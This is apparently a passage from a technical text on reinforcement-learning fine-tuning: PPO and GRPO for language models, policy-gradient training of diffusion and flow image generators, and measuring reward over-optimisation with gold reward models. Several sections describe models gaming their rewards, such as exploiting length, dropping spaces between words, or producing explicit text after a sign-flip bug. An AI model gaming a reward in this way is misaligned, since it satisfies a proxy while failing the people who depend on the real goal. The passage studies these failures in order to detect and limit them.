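| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
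| Replies written in training | 2 million | 1 million |
| Replies per batch | 1,024 (style), 512 (summaries) | 512 (smaller model), 256 (larger) |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.000014 (style), 0.000007 (summaries) | 0.000015 (smaller), 0.000007 (larger) |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 |
| β | 0.03 or 0.1 for summaries, adjusted during style training | 0.05 |
| Value network | shares the policy's network | separate, started from the reward model |

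The discount factor is 1 because the reward applies to the whole reply, so a good ending should not count for less when more words precede it. Making four passes over each batch gets more learning from samples that take a lot of compute to produce. Stiennon and colleagues chose their learning rates from a few small experiments and a rough extrapolation from model size. Both teams trained only on prompts, without a fixed set of answers, so Stiennon and colleagues could use 287,790 posts, including many whose human-written summaries they had rejected as examples for the model to imitate.

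The separate value network was the main change between the two projects. When one network serves as both the policy and the value function, the early errors in value prediction are large, and correcting them can damage the language skills the policy learned in pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two designs and found that separate networks reached a clearly higher proxy reward. This shows that the optimiser works better, but not that the summaries are better.

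Starting the value network from the reward model makes sense because their tasks are similar. The reward model grades finished text, and the value network predicts that grade from unfinished text. Huang and colleagues add that this improves the first updates to the policy, whose direction would be almost random if the value network were randomly initialised. The value network adds to the memory PPO needs, since a full run keeps four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days.

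Ziegler and colleagues also tried to combine the reward model and the policy in one network, hoping that each would help the other learn. They had at most 60,000 human labels to train the reward model, but 2 million replies to train the policy. Maintaining the reward model's performance required many passes over the labels, and it overfitted, so they kept the two networks separate.

Several smaller choices matter more than their size suggests:

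- **Scale.** Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model so that the original model's replies had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. Without a fixed scale, β has no fixed meaning, since doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.
- **Endings.** They gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that lacked a line break in the last part of its allotted length. Huang and colleagues do the same for replies without an end-of-text token, because their reward model learned to give valid scores only at that token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses −10 for replies that run into the length limit.
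- **Dropout.** This common training technique switches off random parts of a network. Huang and colleagues disable it, because it makes the same token's probability differ from one calculation to the next, which corrupts both the KL penalty and the PPO ratio.

### GRPO and other methods without a value network

The value network roughly doubles the number of parameters to train, and Lambert notes that researchers haven't settled on the best way to build one from a language model. If the model writes several replies to each prompt, their average score can serve as a baseline that takes less compute, because it estimates the score a reply to that prompt usually gets.

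The Chinese company DeepSeek took this approach in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each reply i in a group,

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token in the reply gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip. Its standard version subtracts the KL penalty from the objective directly, where PPO for language models folds it into the reward.

Suppose four replies to a prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each reply as a single token, and suppose that after a few gradient steps on this batch the ratios are those in the third column. With ε = 0.2:

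| Score | Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.00 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.20 | −1.25 | makes it less likely |
| 0.4 | −0.33 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.27 | none |
| 0.4 | −0.33 | 0.95 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 | makes it less likely |
| 1.0 | 1.67 | 1.35 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |

The best reply is already 35% more likely than when the model wrote it. Clipping caps its probability ratio of 1.35 at 1.2, so the reply no longer contributes to the gradient for this batch. The worst reply has also become more likely by accident, perhaps because it shares phrases with the best one. Its gradient is not clipped and acts to lower its probability.

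Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the scores are. If the four scores were 0.502, 0.504, 0.504 and 0.510, the advantages would be the same, although the differences between the replies are a hundred times smaller. With a learned reward, differences that small may be just noise, but GRPO trains on them as strongly as on large ones. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. A correct reply has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, but an advantage of 1 if four of the eight are correct. When all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

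A variant named Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. In the example of four replies, its advantages are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying these by 4/3 gives the advantages from an older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each reply with the average of the others. Dr. GRPO gives no extra weight to trivial differences, but as Lambert points out, it also gives less weight to hard problems that the model solved only once in many attempts, which may be the most useful ones to learn from.

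Standard GRPO also has a length bias, because it averages over the tokens in each reply before it averages over replies. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 when it has 1,000. The model can therefore drift towards writing long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length instead of the reply's length, and DAPO averages over all tokens in the batch, so that each token counts equally whichever reply it is in.

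The clip itself can also discard useful information. A token whose probability rises from 1% to 1.5% has a ratio of 1.5 and drops out of the gradient, while a token that starts at 90% can never exceed a ratio of 1.11. The tokens that drop out are thus mostly rare ones, and in a long derivation a rare token may be the step that led to the right answer. Two newer methods address this:

- Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole reply, the geometric mean of the token ratios. A four-token reply with ratios of 1.5, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0 has a mean ratio of 1.08, so with ε = 0.2 all four tokens stay in the gradient.
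- Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) limits the weight on each token's gradient but never sets it to zero. With a limit of 1.2, the first token in that reply would still count, at a weight of 1.2.

According to Lambert, both come from organisations that train very large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network and tend to have unstable token ratios. The benefit in small academic experiments is less clear.

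All of these methods give every token in a reply the same advantage, even if a solution contains nine sound steps and one mistake. They also need large groups for the average to be a good baseline, so part of the computation saved on the value network goes into generating more replies.

### What developers use now

PPO was the standard choice in the first years after ChatGPT. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes GRPO as particularly popular for reasoning tasks, where a checker supplies the reward. DeepSeek used GRPO for its V3 and R1 models. In the many reasoning recipes without a KL penalty, the clip is the only explicit limit on drift. PPO has not disappeared. The open Tülu 3 recipe used it, with a value network initialised from a reward model, even for training on checkable answers.

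This picture comes mostly from developers who publish their methods, since much of the leading companies' work is private. Lambert also thinks the training data matters more than the choice of algorithm, and says many of the algorithms can be tuned to suit a given task. The equations partly support him, because the methods differ only in how they compute the advantage and limit each update.

The scale of training has changed more than the mathematics. The best reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, continued for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That extension took about 4,700 GPU-days, roughly 15 times what Stiennon and colleagues reported, on newer hardware. At this scale, developers often generate text on one set of machines while training on another. The copy of the model that generates text can then lag a few updates behind the copy being trained,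 so its replies are slightly out of date by the time the other copy trains on them.

### What to log, and why to read the samples

The example code in Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, records the policy loss, the value loss, an approximate KL divergence and the clip fraction, which is the share of ratios outside the clip range. The clip fraction is very useful for finding bugs. In a run that generates and trains with the same weights, every ratio is exactly 1 at the first step on a new batch, so a clip fraction above zero at that step means that two calculations of the same probability gave different results. The policy loss is much less useful because training usually rescales the advantages to average zero, which keeps the loss near zero whether or not the model is improving.

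Engineers should plot at least the raw score, the KL divergence from the reference model, and the combined reward. The combined reward can rise because scores improve or because the model drifts less from the reference, and only the separate curves show which happened. Reply length and the share of replies that hit the length limit should be plotted alongside them, since length is one of the easiest features for a model to exploit. In GRPO runs, engineers should also track the share of groups in which every reply got the same score, because the model learns nothing from the reward in those groups.

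Good training curves do not guarantee good output. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the combined reward (the reward model's score minus the KL penalty) was higher than in their other runs, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The model had begun to leave out the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", a fault that would have been obvious from reading a single summary. The KL divergence was also a warning sign, reaching about 50 nats in one run and 85 in the other. But at β = 0.05, 85 nats reduced the combined reward by only 4.25 points, and the reward model's scores more than made up for that.

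Ziegler and colleagues had a worse experience, in which even the KL divergence would have given no warning. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the combined reward would normally produce gibberish, because the penalty for drifting away from ordinary language becomes a bonus. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the two reversals cancelled. The model was in effect maximising

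−r(x,y) − β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

which asks for fluent, natural text that people would rate as badly as possible. The instructions to the labellers said to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening it had to continue.

The team was asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. A plot of the flipped reward would have risen steadily, as in a successful run, and the KL divergence would have stayed under control. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to halt the production line. It would have let any labeller who saw the samples stop the run.

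## Training a diffusion model with policy gradients

PPO needs the probability of each output, which for a diffusion model is an integral over all the paths of noisy pictures that could have ended at the finished one:

p_θ(x₀ | c) = ∫ p(x_T) · p_θ(x_{T−1} | x_T, c) · … · p_θ(x₀ | x₁, c) dx₁ … dx_T

Here c is the prompt, x_T is the pure noise at the start and x₀ is the finished image. The integral has no known closed form, so the method used for language models can't get past its first step.

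Two teams independently found the same workaround in 2023. Black and colleagues called their method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) added a KL penalty in *DPOK*. Both methods use the probability of the path the sampler took rather than the probability of the picture.

### Denoising as a decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a series of decisions. For denoising, the parts are:

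- **State:** the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, (c, t, x_t).
- **Action:** the next, slightly cleaner picture, x_{t−1}.
- **Policy:** a Gaussian distribution over that next picture. The network computes its mean μ_θ(x_t, c, t), and the sampler's settings fix its variance σ_t².
- **Transition:** the picture just drawn becomes part of the next state, with no further randomness.
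- **Reward:** r(x₀, c) after the last step, and zero at every step before it.

Each run starts with a prompt from the training set and a fresh picture of pure noise. Because the policy is Gaussian, the log-probability of a step is simple to compute:

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

Every path ends in exactly one picture, so the average reward over paths equals the average reward over pictures. The derivation of the score-function gradient therefore works for paths just as it did for replies. The logarithm of a path's probability is a sum over its steps, and the term for the starting noise drops out because it does not depend on θ. This gives the first version of DDPO:

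∇J = average of r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

The derivative of a step's log-probability with respect to the mean is (x_{t−1} − μ_θ)/σ_t², and the numerator is the random noise that the sampler added. Suppose the network's mean for one number in the picture was 0.50 and the sampler drew 0.58. Training moves the mean up towards 0.58 if the finished picture scored better than expected, and down if it scored worse. Most of these changes are unrelated to what made the picture score well or badly, but over many pictures the irrelevant ones cancel and the useful ones add up.

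This gradient is valid only for pictures that the current model drew, so it allows one update per batch. The other version of DDPO reuses a batch by weighting each step with a probability ratio, as PPO does for tokens:

∇J = average of r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ρ_t · ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c), where ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

The average now runs over paths sampled from the old model, and PPO's clip removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond a set range. An exact weight would also include the ratios of the earlier steps, which affect how often the model reaches x_t. PPO for text leaves these out too. Black and colleagues found that the version that reuses samples did slightly better on three rewards, probably because it made more updates.

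### The settings that made it work

In each round, Black and colleagues generated 256 pictures with 50 denoising steps each, split them into four batches and made four updates. All 12,800 denoising steps in a round contribute to the gradient. They trained only the denoising network of Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open text-to-image model. A run of 50,000 pictures took about four hours on a pod of Google's TPU chips.

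Black and colleagues used a clip range of 0.0001 for DDPO, where PPO for text commonly uses 0.2. A step with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 0.01 percent. They report that DDPO needed a range this small but give no reason. Fan and colleagues used the same value. Its effect depends on how the code computes the probability ratio, which is worth checking before reusing the value. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers. If the code averages the log-probability over those numbers instead of summing it, a change of 0.0001 in the average is a change of 1.6 in the total, which multiplies the step's probability by about five.

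Black and colleagues also normalised the reward separately for each prompt, by subtracting a running mean, which serves as a baseline, and dividing by a running standard deviation. If the reward favours smaller files, a whale in open water probably scores higher than a zebra in long grass. With one baseline for all prompts, even a whale picture that compressed badly for its prompt would get a positive advantage, and the model would learn little about how to draw either animal in fewer bytes.

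The last choice concerns classifier-free guidance, which most text-to-image models of that period needed to produce good pictures. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = w · ε(x_t, c) + (1 − w) · ε(x_t)

With the weight w = 5 that Black and colleagues used, the guided prediction is five times the prediction with the prompt minus four times the prediction without it. When they trained only the prediction with the prompt, the pictures deteriorated quickly after the first round. They suspect that each update left w badly calibrated, which made the pictures worse in the next round. They solved this by using the guided prediction in training as well as in sampling. This also makes sense mathematically, because the guided prediction sets the mean of the Gaussian that the sampler draws from.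 However, every training step then needs two predictions.

### Reward-weighted regression

A simpler approach keeps the ordinary denoising loss. Reward-weighted regression generates pictures, scores them, and then trains on them as if they were new data, with more weight on the better ones:

weight = exp(k · r(x₀, c)) / Z

Z makes the weights add up to 1, and a larger k gives the best pictures more weight. Black and colleagues used k = 0.2, so a picture that scores one point higher gets 22% more weight. They also tried a version that keeps only the best tenth of the pictures and weights them equally.

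This method treats generation as a decision process with a single step, in which the state is the prompt and the action is the whole picture, so it needs the log-likelihood of the whole picture. Weighting the exact log-likelihood in this way would approximately maximise the reward within a limit on KL divergence. But the method uses the denoising loss, which is only a bound on the log-likelihood, so that result doesn't carry over.

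DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on compressibility, incompressibility and predicted beauty for the same number of scored pictures. The comparison was uneven at first, because reward-weighted regression collected 10,000 pictures per round and so trained on much staler ones. Black and colleagues therefore varied the number of rounds. Fresher pictures helped up to a point and then hurt, and reward-weighted regression did not match DDPO at any setting. They also tested guidance during training, using the version of reward-weighted regression that keeps only the best tenth of pictures. Guidance made no difference after one round but became essential in later rounds.

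Part of the explanation may be that the weights can't be negative. A bad picture gets a small or zero weight, but the loss doesn't push the model away from it. Fan and colleagues add that training on a fixed set of the original model's pictures can only teach the model to imitate the good ones, whereas online training can reach pictures that the original model would rarely generate.

Black and colleagues also ran DDPO on the four prompts used in the main DPOK experiments, with ImageReward, a network trained on human judgements of pictures, as the reward. DDPO scored higher than DPOK on every prompt, even though they trained one model for all four and used no KL penalty. They took the DPOK scores from the published paper and used different settings, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

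Unlike DDPO, DPOK trained a value network in some runs, as PPO does for text, to give each denoising step its own baseline. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the average ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

### A KL penalty for images

Computing a KL penalty for images requires the same integral, because the divergence between two distributions of finished images depends on the probabilities of those images. Fan and colleagues instead penalise an upper bound on the divergence. The derivation has three parts, in which p_θ is the trained model and p_ref is the reference model.

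A finished picture is what remains of a path after everything but its last point has been thrown away. Throwing information away can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. Hence

KL(pictures) ≤ KL(paths)

The KL divergence between paths is the average logarithm of a ratio of two products. Both models start from the same pure noise, so that factor cancels, and the logarithm turns the rest into a sum over steps:

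KL(paths) = Σ_t average of KL( p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) )

where the average runs over noisy pictures x_t that the trained model produces.

Each term compares two Gaussians with the same variance and different means. The log ratio at a point x is (‖x − μ_ref‖² − ‖x − μ_θ‖²) / (2σ_t²). Averaged over draws from the trained model, the first squared distance is ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² plus the variance of the noise, and the second is the variance of the noise alone. The noise cancels, which leaves

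KL(step t) = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²)

The penalty takes little compute. At each step, the program runs the trained network and the reference network on the same noisy image and measures how far apart their predictions are.

The bound can be loose, because two models may produce the same pictures through different denoising steps. The totals are also hard to compare with those for text. Suppose the two means differ by only 0.001 in each of 16,384 numbers at each of 50 steps, and σ_t is 0.1. The KL divergence is then 0.82 nats per step and 41 nats over the whole path, although the shift at any one step would be invisible.

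Fan and colleagues leave out part of the exact gradient to save computation. Changing an early step changes which noisy pictures the later steps receive, and the fine-tuned and original models disagree more on some pictures than on others. The simplified gradient reduces disagreement on the pictures the model reaches, but it does not discourage early steps from leading to pictures where disagreement is high. PPO for text does discourage this, because it includes the penalty in the reward and so penalises earlier tokens for later drift. Fan and colleagues found that the simplified gradient worked well enough.

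### Making a deterministic sampler random

By 2025 many leading image and video generators used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training blends a picture x₀ with noise x₁ along a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

The network learns the velocity v, its estimate of x₁ − x₀ given x_t. To generate a picture, the sampler starts at t = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of v until it reaches t = 0. It adds no noise along the way, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture.

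DDPO fails when each denoising step is deterministic, because the policy then has zero variance and the formula for a step's log-probability divides by zero. The KL divergence per step also becomes infinite if the two models' predictions differ at all. The starting noise still varies, as *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) notes, but the network doesn't choose it, so it contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

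In May 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, both solved this by adding noise to each step and correcting for it. In Flow-GRPO, a step of size Δ becomes

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ · v − (σ_t² Δ / 2t) · n + σ_t √Δ · ε, where n = x_t + (1 − t) · v

The first two terms are the old deterministic step. Substituting the straight-line formula shows that n is the network's estimate of the noise still in the picture. The third term removes a little of that noise, and the last term adds fresh noise ε. If the steps are very small, these two changes balance, and the pictures at every noise level have the same distribution as with the deterministic step. Liu and colleagues prove this by choosing the third term so that the equation for how the distribution changes over time is the same with and without the fresh noise.

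Each step is now a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so the probability ratio and the KL divergence both exist. The divergence is a weighted squared distance between velocities:

KL(step) = (Δ/2) · ( σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t )² · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

Both methods then apply GRPO, which compares several pictures for the same prompt. Xue and colleagues list this among their improvements on DDPO, which they describe as computing advantages globally, though Black and colleagues did normalise for each prompt. DDPO relies on running averages, so prompts must recur during training. GRPO gets its baseline from a single group of pictures, which suits Xue and colleagues' training sets of more than 10,000 prompts. When they used DDPO's objective with the random flow sampler, training always diverged.

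Training depends heavily on the amount of noise. Flow-GRPO sets the noise level to σ_t = a · √(t/(1 − t)), and Liu and colleagues varied a while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text in pictures. At a = 0.1, the pictures for each prompt differed too little and the reward rose slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up training, but raising it further to 1.0 did not help. With still more noise, the pictures were so poor that every reward was zero and the model learned nothing. DanceGRPO uses a constant noise level of 0.3. Lowering it hurt performance, and raising it sometimes made the trained model produce noisy images.

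Xue and colleagues also start every picture in a group from the same noise, because different starting noise made video training unstable and led to reward hacking. A likely reason is that when pictures start from different noise, one may score well only because its starting noise was favourable. Sharing the starting noise means that pictures in a group differ only because of the noise added at each step, which is the part the policy gradient can assign credit to.

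### Training with one sampler and generating with another

After training, both teams went back to a deterministic sampler to generate the pictures they evaluated. The gains should carry over if the random and deterministic samplers produce the same distribution, but the distributions match exactly only when the steps are infinitely small and the velocity is correct.

The random sampler leaves too much noise in the picture when its steps are large. With t = 0.5, a = 0.7 and a perfect noise estimate from the network, one of ten steps of 0.1 should bring the noise level to 0.400. The random step leaves 0.351 of the old noise and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.221, which combine to 0.415, almost 4% too much. With 40 steps, the excess is under 0.2%. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in actual pictures. The two samplers gave images that looked alike with 40 steps, but ten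 random steps caused colour drift and blurred details.

The researchers trained on the ten-step pictures despite their defects, because GRPO depends only on which pictures in a group are better, and all of them have the same defects. Cutting 40 steps to ten made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward, and cutting to five brought no consistent further gain. The improvement carried over when they evaluated the model with 40 deterministic steps. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test in which an object detector checks the number, colour and position of objects.

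The other source of error is harder to measure. The correction works because v is the average velocity for the distribution that the model generates. Policy-gradient training changes v to raise the reward of random paths, and nothing in the reward keeps v consistent with any single distribution. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, warn that the model could degenerate into a chain of Gaussian steps, which would work only with the sampler used in training. This may explain the noisy images that Xue and colleagues got at high noise levels, since they also evaluated with a deterministic sampler. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the mismatch is tolerable at moderate noise.

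Some later methods narrow the gap by using less randomness. MixGRPO and a faster variant of Flow-GRPO add noise only within a short window of steps and train only on those steps. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) applies the idea to a speech generator, placing the window among the early steps. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) skips the conversion and keeps the deterministic sampler throughout.

### Which steps deserve the credit

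All the methods so far give every step in a path the same final reward, except that DPOK adjusts it with a baseline from its value network. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake and contributes to reward hacking. In the early steps the picture is mostly noise, so the final score is a poor measure of whether a particular step was good. In the last steps the composition is fixed, and the only way to gain reward is to exaggerate details.

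They therefore divide denoising into three stages, based on the signal-to-noise ratio and how quickly the predicted picture's match to the prompt is changing. The early stage rewards the model for moving away from the starting noise. Only the middle stage uses the preference score, which it combines with a bonus for variety. The last stage encourages stable convergence. They report an average gain of 26.7% in reward scores.

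By contrast, when Xue and colleagues trained an image version of HunyuanVideo on different subsets of its steps, they found that the first 30% contributed most to the improvement, although training on those alone did worse than training on all of them. The two results may be compatible, since Yan and colleagues' early stage has no fixed length and could end well before the 30% mark. But leaving the preference score out of the early steps is risky on a model where nobody has tried it. Xue and colleagues dropped 40% of the steps at random, which saves computation without assuming anything about which ones matter.

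### Learning from finished pictures

DiffusionNFT abandons the policy gradient. Its method returns to the idea behind reward-weighted regression, training on re-noised pictures with an ordinary flow-matching loss, but it also learns from the bad ones. For each prompt, the old model generates several pictures with any sampler. The program converts each score to a number r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average picture. It then mixes noise into the picture, which gives a target velocity v, and minimises

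r · ‖v₊ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v₋ − v‖²

where v₊ = v_old + b · (v_θ − v_old) and v₋ = v_old − b · (v_θ − v_old)

The constant b sets the strength of the update. v₊ lies in the direction in which the new model has moved from the old one, and v₋ lies equally far in the opposite direction. Fitting v₊ to a good picture pulls the new model towards it, and fitting v₋ to a bad picture pushes the new model away. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best new velocity at each noisy picture:

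v_θ = v_old + (1/b) · average of (2r − 1) · (v − v_old)

The factor 2r − 1 runs from −1 to +1 and acts like an advantage, so an average picture has no effect. Zheng and colleagues found that training on good pictures alone made the model collapse, which supports the suspicion that reward-weighted regression performs worse because it has no negative weights.

This method doesn't need likelihoods, so the sampler can be deterministic and the program can discard the intermediate pictures. Zheng and colleagues also trained without guidance, which would require a second prediction. Dropping guidance lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's starting score on GenEval to 0.24, but training raised it to 0.98 within 1,000 steps. Flow-GRPO used guidance and took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. Over four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO.

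Other successors have improved on Flow-GRPO while keeping the policy gradient. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a GenEval score of 0.97 after 3,800 training steps for TempFlow-GRPO, which assigns credit to individual denoising steps. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth since mid-2025, with versions for video, speech, 3D objects and robot control.

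*DiffusionART* (2026) reports that DiffusionNFT becomes unstable unless engineers carefully tune how slowly the model that generates the pictures follows the model being trained. DiffusionART first combines the rewards for a prompt into one shared direction of improvement. On a video model with 13 billion parameters, it matched the late-stage rewards of DiffusionNFT and the fast variant of Flow-GRPO in about a twelfth of the GPU hours, then exceeded them by 29% and 53%. Those figures are training rewards, so they show that DiffusionART is a stronger optimiser, which also means that it reaches the flaws in a reward sooner.

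### When the reward has a gradient

If the scorer is a neural network, methods such as ReFL and DRaFT can differentiate the score with respect to the picture and carry the gradient back through the sampler to the model's parameters. For a 512-by-512 colour picture, the gradient at the picture has 786,432 numbers, each indicating how to change one colour value. Policy-gradient methods use only a single score for the whole picture and find which changes improve it by trial and error.

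The difficulty is memory, since computing the full gradient means storing or recomputing the network's internal values for every denoising step. Fan and colleagues rejected differentiating through the whole process for this reason and because long chains of derivatives can be numerically unstable. ReFL avoids most of the memory use by differentiating through one late step, and DRaFT can do the same with only the last few. Even so, Xue and colleagues consider memory use a serious obstacle for video, where the scorer is also large.

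Xue and colleagues compared the approaches on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with separate training runs for two rewards. The first, HPS-v2.1, predicts which pictures people prefer, and the second, the CLIP score, measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse pictures.

| Method | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.239 | 0.363 |
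| DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

ReFL scored much higher than DDPO and nearly as high as DanceGRPO. DanceGRPO's small lead is weak evidence that it is the better method, because Xue and colleagues designed it and the methods were compared on the same scores they were trained to maximise. Backpropagating through the scorer, as ReFL does, remains a reasonable choice for still images when the scorer is differentiable.

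A gradient can also steer the sampler directly, without training. Black and colleagues tried this with a predictor of aesthetic ratings on the prompt "wolf". Steering raised the average rating from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO reached 6.63. Steering also took almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for the trained model.

Many useful rewards have no usable gradient. Liu and colleagues used two such rewards. They scored legible text by counting the character edits between the words in the picture and the words in the prompt, and they scored correct counts with an object detector. A scorer that a company offers only through a web service has no usable gradient either. Xue and colleagues removed the gradient from HPS-v2.1 by turning it into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.28, and DanceGRPO still learned from it. Until 2025, a policy gradient was the most effective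 known way to train a diffusion model on such rewards. DiffusionNFT is now another option, because it also needs only the score.

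## Measuring how far a reward can be optimised

A stronger optimiser reaches the flaws in a reward sooner, so developers need to know how far they can push a reward before the outputs get worse. They could pause training at many points and ask people to compare the outputs with the reference model's, but measuring one win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons. A curve with 20 points takes 50,000, and repeating it for 40 reward models takes two million. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead of human judges.

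### A gold model in place of people

Their experiment has four steps:

1. Take the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treat its scores as the truth.
2. Have a language model write pairs of replies to the same prompts, and let the gold model label 100,000 pairs. It always prefers the reply that it scores higher.
3. Train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, and keep the other 10,000 for testing.
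4. Optimise the language model against a proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and score the results with the gold model.

Best-of-n needs no training. The model writes n replies, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting model's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

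One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 replies, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Out of 100 replies, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model scored it −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but when averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly, peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a different gold model and also found that the gold score eventually falls under best-of-n.

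### How far best-of-n moves the model

Always keeping the winner of n draws produces a new distribution over replies, and its KL divergence from the reference model has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the reference model's replies that score below a given reply. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that reply. Therefore

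KL = average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

because log u averages −1/n for the winner.

| n | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.19 | 1.40 | 3.62 | 5.91 | 10.00 |

At the upper end, each extra 2.3 nats requires ten times as many samples, so best-of-n can't go very far from the reference model.

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound in general. If a model gives just two replies, equally often, best-of-n can at most make it always give the better one, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same reply twice in n attempts, which is usually true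 of long replies but not of one-word answers.

The gold score of best-of-n can also be estimated efficiently. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a method that ranks a pool of replies by proxy score, then averages the gold score of the top-ranked reply in every possible subset of size n. With four replies and n = 2, there are six pairs. The first reply ranks highest in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none, so their gold scores get weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The same pool can be used for every smaller n.

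### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R follows simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)
PPO: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b reflects how strongly over-optimisation bends the curve down. Each method has its own values of a and b. The coefficient b is unrelated to the KL coefficient β.

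R peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, this means a − 2b·d = 0, so R peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). For PPO, it means a − b·log d − b = 0, so R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d.

This example uses a = 0.9 and b = 0.15 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for PPO. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| KL (nats) | d | Best-of-n gold score | PPO gold score |
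|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | **1.35** | 1.14 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.00 | 1.45 |
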